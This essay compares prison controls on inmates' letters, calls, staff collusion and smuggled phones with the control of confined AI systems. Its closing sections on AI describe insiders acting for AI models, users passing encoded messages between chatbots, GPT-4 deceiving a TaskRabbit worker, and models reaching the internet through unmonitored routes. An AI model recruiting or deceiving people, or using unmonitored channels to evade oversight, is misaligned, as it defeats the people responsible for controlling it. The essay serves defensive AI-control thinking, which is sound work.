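A court can also cut off an inmate's contacts. Luis Felipe founded the New York branch of the Latin Kings while in state prison and ran it largely by mail. In the early 1990s he wrote letters ordering the murders of members who had crossed him. Prison officials intercepted some of his mail, and prosecutors later used it against him.

After a jury convicted Felipe, a federal judge sentenced him in 1997 to life plus 45 years. The judge also barred him from communicating with anyone except his lawyer and close relatives the court had approved. A federal appeals court upheld the restrictions the following year. His letters were strong evidence that he would use wider contact to run the gang.

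Felipe needed to reach people who would kill for him, so limiting his contacts to a short list of approved relatives made sense. Abdel-Rahman needed to reach only one person willing to speak to a reporter, and a list that included his lawyers couldn't rule that out.

### Five thousand objections

The Bureau's 2001 rule closed part of this gap by allowing officials to monitor an inmate's conversations with lawyers if the Attorney General first certifies reasonable suspicion that the inmate may use those conversations to further violence or terrorism. About 5,000 people and organisations objected, though all but 44 of the comments were versions of two form letters. The Bureau replied in the final version of *National Security; Prevention of Acts of Violence and Terrorism* (2007).

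The main objection was that monitoring breaches lawyer-client privilege and denies inmates the effective legal help that the Constitution guarantees. The Bureau relied on a 1977 Supreme Court case in which an undercover informant sat in on a defendant's meetings with his lawyer. The Court found no violation, because the informant had not attended to learn the defence's strategy and had not passed it to the prosecution. The Bureau also pointed out that privilege has never protected plans for future crimes, even if the lawyer does not know about them.

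The rule requires officials to tell the inmate and the lawyer that they are listening. A separate "privilege team" must do the monitoring, and it may share what it hears with investigators or prosecutors only if a judge agrees or violence is imminent. By 2007 the government had used this power only once, against a lawyer who had already carried improper messages to and from her client. The Bureau did not name her, but the description fits Stewart.

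These rules offer some protection, and using the power only once in more than five years suggests restraint. But a defendant may still avoid telling his lawyer something damaging if a government employee is listening, even if rules limit who can be told. Privileged information can also reach prosecutors by accident. In a case the Bureau cited, a drug enforcement agent who was screening prison recordings for privileged calls mistakenly described one in a memo. The prosecutor started reading the memo and stopped when he realised it described a privileged call.

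Some commenters thought it unjust to apply the rule to people awaiting trial, since no court had convicted them. The Bureau answered that such inmates could be just as dangerous, and that the Attorney General would review each case carefully. An inmate can challenge his SAMs through the prison system's complaints procedure, but this is a weak check if the Bureau has withheld some of the reasons for them and the decision he is challenging is the Attorney General's.

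The harm to inmates and their families is easier to see. SAMs often separate an inmate from other inmates, and visitors may not touch him. If the FBI falls behind with translation, he can wait a year or more for a letter from his mother. The inspectors called delays of 6 to 18 months unreasonable, even though they wanted more monitoring overall.

The renewal rule makes this drawback worse. An inmate who sends only harmless letters for ten years may have given up violence, or he may have had no chance to arrange any. Officials can reasonably say they don't know which, so they can renew the order every year whatever he does.

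### Do SAMs work?

Nobody has measured this properly. Stewart's case is a clear breach, and there are signs of other attempts that failed. The auditors learned that one inmate under SAMs, held outside the Bureau's system, had asked another inmate to send an email for him. That inmate refused and told staff. If he had agreed, the FBI's monitors might never have known.

In May 2006 the Bureau held 146 international terrorists, 25 of them under SAMs. It would be difficult to judge the effect of SAMs by comparing these 25 with the other 121, because officials choose inmates for SAMs who seem more dangerous. If both groups sent the same number of harmful messages, SAMs might have prevented a great many or none at all. The groups are also too small for us to learn much about rare events, such as a killing ordered from prison.

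SAMs still very likely reduce harmful communication. Under the standard conditions, the three bombers could not have written to Spanish extremists, because the extremists were not their relatives. Rayful Edmond could not have run his drug business on so few calls. A short coded order is harder to stop. Six handwritten pages of about 300 words each contain roughly 8,000 letters, enough to hide a 1,600-letter message in the Aryan Brotherhood's cipher. The FBI has up to 60 working days to look for a code, but it might still miss an agreed phrase about a baby, which a relative could then pass on.

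### What similar limits would cost an AI operator

An AI operator could copy the main features of SAMs by limiting how much a system writes, deciding who may read it and checking every output before release. Having less text to check makes careful review practical, and a short list of readers makes it harder for the AI to reach someone who would act on a harmful message. Checking before release is also a safer default, because outputs wait if reviewers fall behind. Most letters waited when FBI translators fell behind, whereas the email system delivered other high-risk inmates' messages unread when Bureau staff could not keep up.

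Restrictions this tight would make an AI far less useful. A language model can write six pages in less than a minute, so a limit of six pages a week would leave it idle almost all the time. It could not work as a coding assistant or hold an ordinary conversation. Such a limit might suit a few valuable questions whose short answers people can check, such as where a long proof goes wrong. For most other work, customers would choose a less restricted system.

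A backlog would also pressure the operator, as it did the FBI agent who released a letter unread. The people waiting would be paying customers, who have more influence than prisoners. Some would ask for an exemption, perhaps because their work was confidential, and Stewart's case shows how much damage one exempt channel can do. As a compromise modeled on the Bureau's privilege team, a separate reviewer could read the confidential output and report only specified dangers, keeping the rest from the operator's other staff. Customers would have to trust that separation, much as defendants do.

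Unlike the prison system, an operator can start every new AI under tight limits and relax them later. The government needs evidence against a particular inmate before it can impose SAMs, and nobody proposed SAMs for the three bombers until they had written their letters. But an operator that starts with tight limits would face the same problem as the officials who renew SAMs, because good behavior under those limits doesn't show how an AI would behave with more freedom.

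## The Baltimore jail and staff who collude

Limits on letters and calls work only if staff enforce them. At the Baltimore City Detention Center, a jail run by the state of Maryland, officers smuggled phones and drugs to the Black Guerrilla Family gang and warned its members about searches. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged 44 people, 27 of them correctional officers. Four of the officers had become pregnant by the gang's leader, an inmate named Tavon White.

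### A jail with a commander

White entered the jail in 2009 to await trial for attempted murder and became the gang's commander there in 2011, according to *BGF Leader Tavon White Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. He stayed until 2013, far longer than most detainees. *Special Joint Commission on Public Safety and Security*, a 2013 report for Maryland's legislature by Cherry, Eastwood and colleagues, put the average stay in the city's detention facilities at 42 days. But on one day in May 2013, 37 percent of the jail's detainees had been there for more than six months, which gave them and the officers time to get to know one another.

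In January 2013 the FBI recorded White telling a friend, "This is my jail." He said nobody could stab or hit anyone there without his permission. *This Is My Jail* (Toobin, 2014) describes how his power depended on trade. The gang sold drugs, tobacco and food, and inmates paid by texting the codes of prepaid debit cards on smuggled phones. White bought a BMW and a Mercedes-Benz while in custody.

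The trade could easily cover the bribes. Another gang leader, Joseph Young, had an inmate buy marijuana at $350 an ounce and sell it in one-gram bags for $50 each, a profit of $1,050 per ounce, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Two Correctional Officers, Two Inmates And A Jail Contract Employee Convicted*. White testified that one officer usually charged $300 to bring in a single item, such as an ounce of marijuana, or $500 for three, Fox News reported. A $300 bribe would have taken less than a third of Young's profit on an ounce. White also said he had paid one of the officers on trial at least $10,000, according to CBS News' *Alleged BGF Leader Takes The Stand Again*.

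Officers brought the goods through the main entrances, hidden in their underwear, hair, shoes and sandwiches or inside their bodies. Some inmates had jobs as "working men", which let them move freely around the jail. White said the gang decided which inmates the officers could choose for these jobs, so it controlled distribution as well as supply.

### Why officers agreed

The simplest reason officers colluded was money. White testified that he never forced an officer to take part, because he had the mothers of his children and "plenty of other guards willing to do it for money". But the DEA's *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013) reports that in February 2013 he had told one officer, Adrena Rice, that inmates had to obey him even if he ordered them to attack an officer. Officers who worked among those inmates may have felt less free to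 refuse than White claimed.

Prosecutors said White and others also began sexual relationships with officers to gain influence over them. Gang documents instructed members to target officers with low self-esteem and insecurities, according to Black America Web's *Allegations of Sex, Drugs Roil Baltimore Jail* (2013). White allegedly gave one officer a diamond ring and provided three with luxury cars, so it is hard to separate attachment from bribery. Michelle McNair, a kitchen worker, also had mixed motives. She smuggled drugs partly to repay White and partly for money, and stopped helping another gang leader when he didn't pay her.

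Officers also believed the jail was unlikely to fire or seriously discipline them even if it caught them smuggling, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *19 New Defendants, Including 14 Correctional Officers, Indicted For Federal Racketeering*.

In the 1950s, the sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey and described a slower route to collusion. A guard can't run a cellblock by force alone, so he overlooks small violations in return for general good order and lets inmates take over some of his minor duties. If he later tries to be strict, an inmate can threaten to report the violations the guard overlooked. Sykes studied only one prison and could not measure how often small favours grew into serious corruption, but his account explains how an honest officer can come to collude with inmates without ever deciding to.

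Something similar may have happened to the jail's managers. At White's sentencing, the prosecutor said he had become "a favorite of prison officials because he quelled violence", according to KSL's *Inmate at center of Baltimore jail scandal gets 12 years*. Simms's *Defense attorneys begin questioning Tavon White* reports White's testimony that officials had asked him to help reduce violence. Both men had reasons to present White favourably, since he was the government's main witness. If they were right, managers benefited from his control of the jail without taking bribes, which would have given them a reason not to look closely at how he kept it.

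### Thirty officers from outside Baltimore

The jail's searches did little harm to the gang because officers warned it about them. The FBI intercepted warnings from two officers, one in December 2012 and one in January 2013. After the second warning, White said he would call everyone in his phone to let them know.

Local, state and federal agencies had formed a task force on Maryland's prisons in 2011, and its work led to the case. On 14 February 2013, senior prison officials secretly arranged for 30 trusted officers from outside Baltimore to search gang members and their cells alongside federal agents. This time nobody seems to have warned White, and the searchers found what the DEA called important evidence. The gang had used smuggled phones to avoid the jail's monitored telephones, but those phones also gave the FBI recordings of the gang's leader describing how he ran the jail.

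Prosecutors charged 25 people in April 2013. White pleaded guilty and cooperated, and that November prosecutors charged 19 more. Thirty-five defendants pleaded guilty, a jury convicted five and acquitted three, and one died, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Two Former Correctional Officers Sentenced To Prison For A Racketeering Conspiracy* (2015). Those convicted included 24 of the 27 officers. Antonia Allison got 20 months. Ashley Newton got 51 months. She had smuggled pills almost daily and opened cell doors for gang members, which led to at least one beating. White got 12 years, to run alongside a 20-year state sentence for attempted murder.

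The three people the jury acquitted were all former officers. White had testified that one of them had joined the gang and recited its oath to him. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but the acquittals are a reason to treat his uncorroborated claims with some caution.

### How many staff collude?

The 27 charged officers equal about 4 percent of the roughly 650 who worked at the jail, though the case also covered connected buildings. Maryland's prisons secretary said that 99 percent of the state's officers did their jobs with integrity. One inmate witness estimated that 60 to 75 percent of the jail's female officers, who made up three-quarters of its officers, were smuggling or having sexual relationships with inmates. The inmate may well have exaggerated, and prosecutors can only charge people they have evidence against. The true share therefore probably lies between the share charged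 and the inmate's estimate, which is a very wide range even after one of the most thorough investigations of an American jail.

Other figures have the same weakness. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in 2023 that police had arrested at least 360 Georgia prison employees on contraband charges since 2018, and that the prisons had fired another 25 who weren't arrested. These figures show that Baltimore was not unique, but not whether Georgia's staff are more corrupt than other states', because a state that investigates more will also arrest more.

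The Federal Bureau of Prisons lacked reliable counts of the contraband it found, so it could not easily tell whether a new control had reduced smuggling. In the *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contraband Interdiction Efforts* (2016), the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the Bureau used several systems to record different kinds of contraband, and called the resulting data "confusing and incomplete".

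Collusion can require only a single person. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in its 2020 audit that a contractor had let inmates use an unmonitored telephone, so they could avoid the recording system without a code or a smuggled phone.

Monitors had also missed the letter from an inmate's wife about compromising a member of staff. A monitor looking for drug deals and planned attacks might not see friendly interest in a colleague as a threat. But a message about recruiting an insider may matter more than one about a single crime, because the insider can help with many more.

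### Searching and vetting staff

Searching staff is the most direct remedy for smuggling. Maryland's prisons department told the legislature's commission that everyone entering a prison, including officers, had to go through a metal detector and a thorough pat-down. Toobin reported that guards at the Baltimore jail faced "cursory or nonexistent searches". Both accounts could be accurate if staff didn't follow the written policy.

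Federal prisons had a similar problem. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined drug smuggling in 2003, and in 2016 it found that the Federal Bureau of Prisons still lacked an effective policy for searching staff. In 2021 the office reported that video from one prison showed night-shift staff walking around the metal detector without being screened. The Bureau then ordered tighter screening, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

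Searches catch some smugglers. In January 2019, a search of an officer and her car as she arrived at the Jessup prison in Maryland found bags of a synthetic drug she meant to smuggle in, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But a Maryland prisons official testified that a pat-down won't find drugs inside a body cavity. Full-body scanners might, and the commission wanted the state to evaluate them, but the prisons secretary called them "a privacy issue", WFDD reported. No scanner can detect an officer who carries only information, such as the date of the next search.

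The commission also wanted the state to give every applicant for an officer's job a polygraph test, for about $340,000 a year, partly to keep out people with gang ties. This is a doubtful use of the money, because the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. Background checks may do better, and the Inspector General argued in 2011 that more thorough screening of federal applicants could reduce misconduct. Even perfect vetting would not stop an inmate from recruiting an officer years after she is hired.

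### Pay, rotation and working in pairs

Higher pay gives officers more to lose, but it can't easily match what they could make by smuggling. An officer who made one $500 delivery a week would earn an extra $26,000 a year. Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, and the economists Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that officers on the highways then took larger bribes from truck drivers. Ghana's roads are very different from an American jail, but the result suggests that a raise alone may not help. A raise would probably do more if officers also expected to lose their jobs for smuggling. The commission recommended letting the department suspend officers without pay once they are charged with bringing in contraband, even if the charge is a misdemeanour.

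Rotation has better evidence, though most of it comes from the laboratory. Klaus Abbink (2004) had participants play a game in which one player could bribe another, acting as an official, for a favourable decision. When he matched them with new partners in every round, they paid lower bribes and the officials made fewer harmful decisions than when partners stayed together. A briber has less reason to trust an official he won't meet again, so rotation should make it harder for an inmate to build a relationship with an officer over several months.

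Moving officers between cellblocks may do less against an organised gang. An officer who is moved can find new customers in the next cellblock, and an inmate can bribe the officer's replacement. At another Baltimore jail in 2020, an inmate bribed a second officer with $500 after the first stopped coming to work, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland.

Rotation would also remove people like Leavenworth's permanent telephone monitor, who did the job well because she knew the inmates. A prison could avoid much of this loss by rotating the officers who spend their days with inmates and leaving the people who study recordings in place. These analysts would still need checking, but inmates would have fewer chances to befriend or threaten them.

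Requiring two people to be present makes bribery more expensive, provided the two are independent. If 4 percent of officers were corrupt and a manager paired them at random, both members of a pair would be corrupt only about once in 625 pairings. If 60 percent were corrupt, both would be corrupt more than a third of the time. The pairs in Baltimore were also not random, and an officer who is friends with the other may cover for them instead of checking them. Officers there helped one another smuggle, and prosecutors alleged that one officer stood guard outside a closet while a colleague had sex with an inmate inside.

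### Outside investigators

The Baltimore case supports outside investigation more strongly than any other remedy, because people who did not work at the jail gathered the evidence and carried out the search, which nobody leaked. But it is only one case, and a field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken (2007) provides stronger evidence about audits, although it concerned road building in Indonesian villages. He told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. In those villages, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. This suggests that people steal less when they expect an outsider to check, though some theft continued and a prison might respond differently.

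The Maryland commission recommended that outsiders audit each prison's security every three years. Audits at that interval can find a metal detector that staff have stopped using, but they are probably too rare to worry an officer who smuggles every week. Ordinary call monitoring can also expose staff who collude. On a recorded call in March 2022, an inmate in Prince George's County, Maryland, asked his girlfriend, a jail officer, whether she was bringing the "meals". The jail suspended her when she arrived for work that day, according to Southern Maryland News Net.

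Governor Larry Hogan ordered the men's jail in Baltimore closed in July 2015 and said the gang had kept a stronghold there for years, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Md. Governor Orders Closure Of 'Deplorable' Baltimore City Jail* (2015). The state moved 1,100 detainees in a few weeks and transferred the 772 affected employees to nearby facilities, according to the State of Maryland's *Last man to be transferred from BCDC*. The closure got rid of blind corners and dark corridors, but it left the same incentives at the other jails. Between 2018 and 2020, the inmate who paid the $500 bribe had three officers working for him, one of whom he offered designer sunglasses. At a third Baltimore facility, an officer took part in a smuggling scheme in 2020 while in a romantic relationship, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland.

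### People who act for an AI

AI systems could also get help from insiders. People have already acted on behalf of AI systems for some of the same reasons that officers helped White, usually with no sign that the system was trying to recruit them. No public case matches Baltimore, where an organised group set out to recruit its guards.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, acted out of a belief that LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released, was a person. He came to believe this while testing whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript of his conversations with it, and he said he had invited a lawyer to his home to speak with LaMDA after it asked for one. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

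Lemoine's job was similar to a prison monitor's, and reading LaMDA's output changed his mind. He acted openly and did not give LaMDA any wider access, so comparing him to an officer who sells drugs would be unfair. But the case shows that someone a company chose to check a system's text can end up taking the system's side. It does not show that LaMDA intended this, since a model trained on human writing can produce a moving plea for its rights simply because the conversation has led in that direction.

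Attachment can affect many more people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown fond of the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Customers are entitled to complain about a product, and OpenAI retired the model the following February anyway. But the protests briefly reversed a decision about which model would keep running.

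Some users have gone further and carried messages between systems, as Adele Lopez described in a 2025 LessWrong essay based on public posts. Users shared texts that their chatbots had written for other chatbots, including prompts meant to bring out the same personality in another model. Some exchanges were encoded so that people could not easily read them. Her examples suggest that an AI can sometimes have a willing associate outside, as many prisoners do, but they can't show how common this is or whether any model had a goal beyond continuing the conversation.

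People may also help an AI because they gain from it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a social media account whose posts came from a language model. An anonymous person later created a cryptocurrency linked to the account's jokes, the account promoted it, and its total value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. Although much of this was a joke or a gamble, everyone who held the coin then had a financial reason to want the account to keep posting. Employees of an AI company whose bonuses depend on a product launch also have a reason to overlook a warning sign, much as managers in Baltimore may have had a reason to leave White alone.

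The clearest early example of an AI deliberately recruiting a person comes from a test. In 2023 researchers studying GPT-4 had it seek help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved an online puzzle for it. The researchers had set the task and carried out some of the steps. The test showed that a model could deceive someone into doing a small job, but because the worker did not know he was helping an AI, it did not show that a model could win over an employee who knew what it was.

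The distinction affects how an operator investigates. If a model is recruiting people deliberately, it may treat staff who can change its access differently from other users, for example by flattering them more or asking them more personal questions. The operator could detect this by comparing conversations across users. If a person becomes attached without any such effort by the model, the model may write to them much as it writes to everyone else, and the warning signs will be in the person's behavior.

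Some of the prison remedies work against both. An operator can separate the people who talk with a system from those who can widen its access, and require two people to approve any change. Neither approver should have spent weeks talking to the system, because the same text could then have influenced them both. The operator can also rotate the people who hold long conversations with the system while keeping experienced analysts reviewing the logs. Outside evaluators can check whether staff follow these rules, since colleagues may be reluctant to report a friend.

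The problem is harder than it was in Baltimore because a popular AI system may speak to millions of people, whereas White could speak to a few hundred officers. If the system had ten million users and one in 100,000 became willing to break a rule for it, that would be 100 people. Most of them could do little beyond passing on its messages, so the company's own staff are the greater concern, even though there are far fewer of them.

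Controls on staff can also go too far. An employee who thinks a company is mistreating its AI system, or is wrong to confine it, may have a reasonable argument, and treating every such opinion as a security threat would teach employees to hide their views. Lemoine's managers at least knew what he believed. An operator would do better to give employees like him a formal way to object, and to base access on what their jobs require, regardless of their views on AI.

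## Smuggled phones and the channel nobody monitors

An inmate with a smuggled phone can call anyone at any hour without needing a code or a sympathetic lawyer, and the prison has no recording to check afterwards. All 50 states treat such phones as contraband, according to the FCC, but officers carried them into the Baltimore jail, and elsewhere people fly them in by drone.

### A captain at Lee Correctional

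Captain Robert Johnson was in charge of finding contraband phones at Lee Correctional Institution in Bishopville, South Carolina. The FCC's chairman recalled in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025) that inmates thought he was too good at it. Early one morning in March 2010, a former inmate broke into Johnson's home and shot him six times, but he survived. An inmate had used a smuggled phone to arrange the attack.

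Anthony Jones ordered his step-brother's murder on an ordinary prison telephone, so this kind of crime doesn't require a smuggled phone. But recordings of his calls helped to convict him, and a prison that listened in time could have warned the victim. South Carolina had no such chance to warn Johnson, because the attack on him was arranged on a smuggled phone that nobody monitored.

Phones matter even more for crimes that take a lot of talking. On 10 November 2026 federal authorities announced charges against 36 people over a scheme to bring fentanyl and cocaine from Mexico into South Carolina and launder the money. Inmates allegedly managed the scheme on smuggled phones, according to WSOC-TV's *Inmates used smuggled cellphones to move fentanyl and cocaine into South Carolina* (2026). A tight limit on official calls might have stopped Rayful Edmond, but it wouldn't restrict calls that a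 dealer makes on a smuggled phone.

### The Aryan Brotherhood in California

Smuggled phones also played a large part in a recent case against the Aryan Brotherhood in California's state prisons. Ronald Yandell and Billy Sylvester ran a heroin and methamphetamine business from the cell they shared, and used the phones to direct drug deals and murders. A jury convicted them and a third leader, Danny Troxell, in 2024, according to the DEA's *Three Aryan Brotherhood Prison Gang Members Convicted of Murder*. All three received life sentences.

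The phones probably mattered more to the drug business than to the killings, because several victims were inmates whom the gang could reach by word of mouth. Even for drugs, blocking every phone in the prison would have left other routes open. Sharman, in *Last of 16 Sentenced in California Prison Aryan Brotherhood Case*, describes how Kristin Demar, the wife of a member, posed as a disabled lawyer's paralegal and smuggled drugs to Yandell in the lawyer's wheelchair.

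The phones also helped investigators, who tapped them in 2016 and used the recordings as evidence. In April 2024 another recorded call exposed an apparent plot to kill Troxell's lawyer.

### How many phones are there?

Authorities seize as many as 25,000 phones a year in US jails and prisons, according to an FCC figure that WSOC-TV reported. The FCC has said that two of the "participating facilities" in a count recovered more than 6,000 phones each. If both figures come from the same count, those two participants account for almost half the phones, so the count probably leaves out many prisons.

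Other figures are less believable. WSOC-TV also cites the FCC as saying that nearly 500,000 inmates have access to wireless devices, which would be about a quarter of everyone in American prisons and jails. That might be possible if inmates share phones widely, but it is hard to see how anyone could know. *FCC voting on phone jamming to crack down on crimes* (WSOC-TV, 2026) attributes to Carr the claim that thousands of phones enter South Carolina's prisons every day. Even 1,000 a day would be more than 20 phones a year for each of the state's roughly 16,000 prisoners.

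The number of phones seized is a poor guide to the number in a prison because it also depends on how hard staff look. If a prison has 1,000 phones and staff find 30 percent of them, they seize 300. The next year they might seize 150 because half the phones have gone, or because staff searched half as much. California's prisons seized 261 phones in 2006 and more than 10,000 in 2010. Phones almost certainly became more common in those years, but the prisons were also looking harder, and we can't tell from the totals how much of the rise came from each.

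A prison could better estimate how many phones inmates have by using two independent methods. Suppose radio equipment identifies 400 phones, and a separate search finds 100, of which the equipment had already identified 50. The equipment seems to detect about half of all phones, so the prison probably has around 800. The actual number is likely to be higher, because both methods tend to miss a well-hidden phone that its owner rarely switches on.

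### Four ways to stop a phone

Searching is the oldest method. Officers go through cells by hand or with dogs and metal detectors. A search can recover a phone with its messages and contacts, but the owner can buy another. Searches also fail when staff warn inmates about them. Johnson's case shows that doing the job well can put an officer in danger.

Managed access is a private cellular network that covers the prison. Phones normally connect to the strongest suitable signal, so inside the walls they connect to the prison's network instead of a commercial tower. The network checks each phone against a list, puts through calls from authorised phones and emergency calls, and blocks the rest. It has to support every frequency and technology that nearby commercial carriers use, so when a carrier upgrades its network, phones can bypass the prison's until the prison upgrades too. The signal also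 has to be strong enough to keep phones near windows from reaching an outside tower, but not so strong that it captures the phones of people driving past.

Disabling a phone starts with similar equipment, which the FCC calls a contraband interdiction system. It can capture calls and collect the identifying numbers of the phones that make them. Under the FCC's *Promoting Technological Solutions To Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2021), carriers must disable a phone detected in a prison once they receive a request that meets certain conditions. Other people's phones keep working as long as the identification is right. But the inmate can replace the phone, and the prison then has to identify the new one.

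A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies phones use, so phones can't make out the signal from the tower. The prison doesn't need a list of phones or help from the carriers, but the jammer blocks officers' phones within range as well as inmates'.

| | Search | Managed access | Disabling | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inmate replaces his phone | Staff must find the new one | Blocks the new one too | Staff must identify the new one | Blocks the new one too |
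| An inmate gets onto a staff Wi-Fi network | Can still find the phone | No effect | No effect | Works only if the jammer covers Wi-Fi frequencies |
| An officer's own phone | No effect | Works if authorised | No effect unless misidentified | Stops working |
| What investigators get | The phone and its contents | A record of attempted calls | The phone's identity | Nothing |

### Costs and results

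In 2012 the prison telephone company Global Tel*Link agreed to install managed access in California's 33 state prisons, at an estimated cost of $16.5 million to $33 million. The company would pay, and expected to recover the money from inmates who went back to using its official telephones.

An 11-day trial of managed access at one California prison in 2011 detected about 2,600 devices and blocked roughly 25,000 attempts to call, text or go online. Use was heavy, although some of the devices may have belonged to staff or visitors. The California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state government, nevertheless concluded in 2012 that managed access was not ready for wide use, and recommended more thorough screening of people and goods entering prisons.

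South Carolina tried disabling phones in 2023 at Lee, Johnson's old prison. Officials called the pilot a success and reported that carriers had cut off about 800 phones. That count doesn't show how many inmates bought replacements or whether they committed fewer crimes. The state's officials were still pressing for jamming three years later, so they evidently didn't think disabling phones was enough.

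The federal government tested a low-power jammer at a federal prison in Cumberland, Maryland, in 2018. It blocked phones inside a cell and caused no disruption 20 feet outside the wall. The test is useful evidence about interference, but it did not measure any effect on crime.

In a better evaluation, prisons would install a system in random order, and researchers would compare those that had it with those still waiting. They could count the crimes that investigators traced to a cell and the minutes inmates spent on official telephones. If blocking works, official calling should rise, as Global Tel*Link was betting it would.

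### The vote to allow jamming

For 90 years, the FCC has banned anyone outside the federal government from jamming wireless signals. On 19 November 2026, its commissioners voted unanimously to let state prisons jam them. The order creates a new category of unauthorised wireless signals that includes signals from contraband phones (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order*).

That category exists to get around a legal obstacle. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. The FCC reasons that a prison can legally jam a contraband phone if the phone's signal is unauthorised. AT&T, Verizon and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, argued that the agency had no authority to allow this, according to *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (2026), from Rep. David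 Kustoff's office. The technology think tank ITIF argued in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that even if the FCC is right about contraband phones, a jammer also interferes with lawful phones nearby. That objection seems hard to answer, and a court may have to decide whether it makes the rule illegal.

The rule allows jamming but does not require it, according to a report published before the vote (Keith, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Prison Cell Phone Jamming Rule Thursday, Carr Says*). Prisons and county jails must first seek permission, and the rules include safeguards for nearby service (NEA Report, 2026, *FCC Clears Way for Arkansas Prisons and Jails to Jam Contraband Cellphones*). The timetable therefore depends largely on the states. South Carolina's corrections director said in October that the state was ready to jam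 inmates' living quarters as soon as the FCC approved (Washington, 2026, *FCC move could allow South Carolina prisons to jam illegal cellphones*). Oklahoma planned to start with a pilot at one maximum-security prison (Filter, *FCC Moves Forward With Prison Cell Phone Signal-Jamming*).

CTIA had asked for stronger safeguards a week before the vote. It said a recent test at a South Carolina prison had interfered with lawful communications inside and outside the prison, and warned that jamming could block 911 calls and emergency alerts (Keith, 2026, *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC's Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*). CTIA's members have a commercial interest in keeping control of their frequencies, but Commissioner Anna Gomez had also worried about unintended consequences when she voted for the proposal in 2025, Prison Legal News reported.

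Supporters of jamming can reply that limiting it to the living quarters keeps the signal away from roads and houses. The Cumberland result supports them, and it doesn't necessarily contradict CTIA's account of South Carolina. The signal from a low-power jammer aimed at one cell is much easier to contain than the signal from a system covering whole buildings. A remote prison also has fewer neighbours to disturb than a city jail. But a prison that jams has little reason to count its neighbours' dropped calls, so it may underestimate the disruption it causes.

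### What a total block would cost

Some inmates use smuggled phones in ways that serve the public. Jeremy Busby, a journalist imprisoned in Texas, got one after 20 years inside. In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Smartphones transform prison journalism. The FCC wants to jam them*, Busby argues that phones let inmates document abuses in places that shut reporters out. He suspects that officials want jamming mainly for censorship, and asks whether they would let every inmate have a video camera instead.

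His suspicion about motives is too broad, given what happened to Johnson, but his point about evidence is much stronger. The 2025 documentary *The Alabama Solution* relied heavily on footage that inmates filmed on contraband phones in Alabama's prisons, and no official channel would have carried it.

Inmates also use smuggled phones to talk to their children and to study. Prisons could meet most of those needs with cheap calls and decent tablets. But official channels can't replace a smuggled phone for exposing the prison itself, because the staff who control them are the people the inmate wants to accuse. A state that jams phones should at least give inspectors and journalists more access to its prisons, though the case for jamming doesn't require this.

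Investigators would also lose a source of evidence. The FBI got its recordings of Tavon White in Baltimore from smuggled phones, and the DEA got its evidence against Yandell the same way. But investigators can tap only a few phones, and they would have to tolerate all the others to keep this source.

### Do strict official channels create demand?

If official calls are expensive or scarce, more inmates might pay for a smuggled phone. The best-known evidence comes from New York, whose prison department told the FCC that it had seized fewer than 100 phones in 2012, while systems of similar size seized more than 10,000 a year. It partly credited its low call prices of about 5 cents a minute. Even a large difference in searching probably wouldn't explain the whole gap. But the states differ in many other ways, and the conclusion came from New York's own prison officials. Several states have since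 made prison calls free, including California in 2023, so researchers could now look for a change within a single state.

Interviews with prisoners in England and Wales suggest the same. In a 2018 Ministry of Justice report, Anna Ellison and colleagues found that people wanted illicit phones partly to contact their families, because the official phones were expensive and lacked privacy, and that others wanted them for crime.

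Inmates in South Carolina reportedly pay up to $8,000 for a smuggled phone, more than the price of prison phone calls can explain. At the current federal cap of 11 cents a minute, $8,000 would buy about 72,700 minutes of calls, or 13 fifteen-minute calls every day for a year. Someone who pays that much wants privacy or the internet, or plans to earn the money back by running a business or renting the phone to other inmates.

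So cheaper calls would probably draw inmates who only want to talk to their families away from smuggled phones, but not the determined criminals. That would still help, because smugglers would have fewer customers and earn less, and investigators would have fewer phones to sort through.

It also means that a cap on official calls can push inmates toward smuggled phones. The federal limit of 300 minutes a month makes monitoring more manageable, but a father who has used his minutes by the 20th has a new reason to borrow a phone. Better monitoring has a similar effect on inmates who are planning crimes. If a prison starts listening to every official call and the number of suspicious calls falls by half, the inmates may have given up their plans or moved them to smuggled phones. The drop would look like success in the monitors' figures in either case.

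### The route that isn't on the list

An AI operator can make the same mistake. Reading every answer a system gives won't reveal a network connection that somebody left open, and AI companies have already had models reach the internet by routes the companies had not planned. The system might also be able to write to a shared folder, or put text into an error report that another program reads. A clean record on the official channel is no evidence that these other routes are closed.

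Demand for unmonitored channels can come from the operator's own staff. If the approved way to get a result out of a confined system takes two days, an engineer with a deadline may add a quicker one and forget to remove it. The engineer doesn't have to be corrupt, or even know that the system could misuse the connection. An operator should therefore make the approved route fast enough that honest people will use it.

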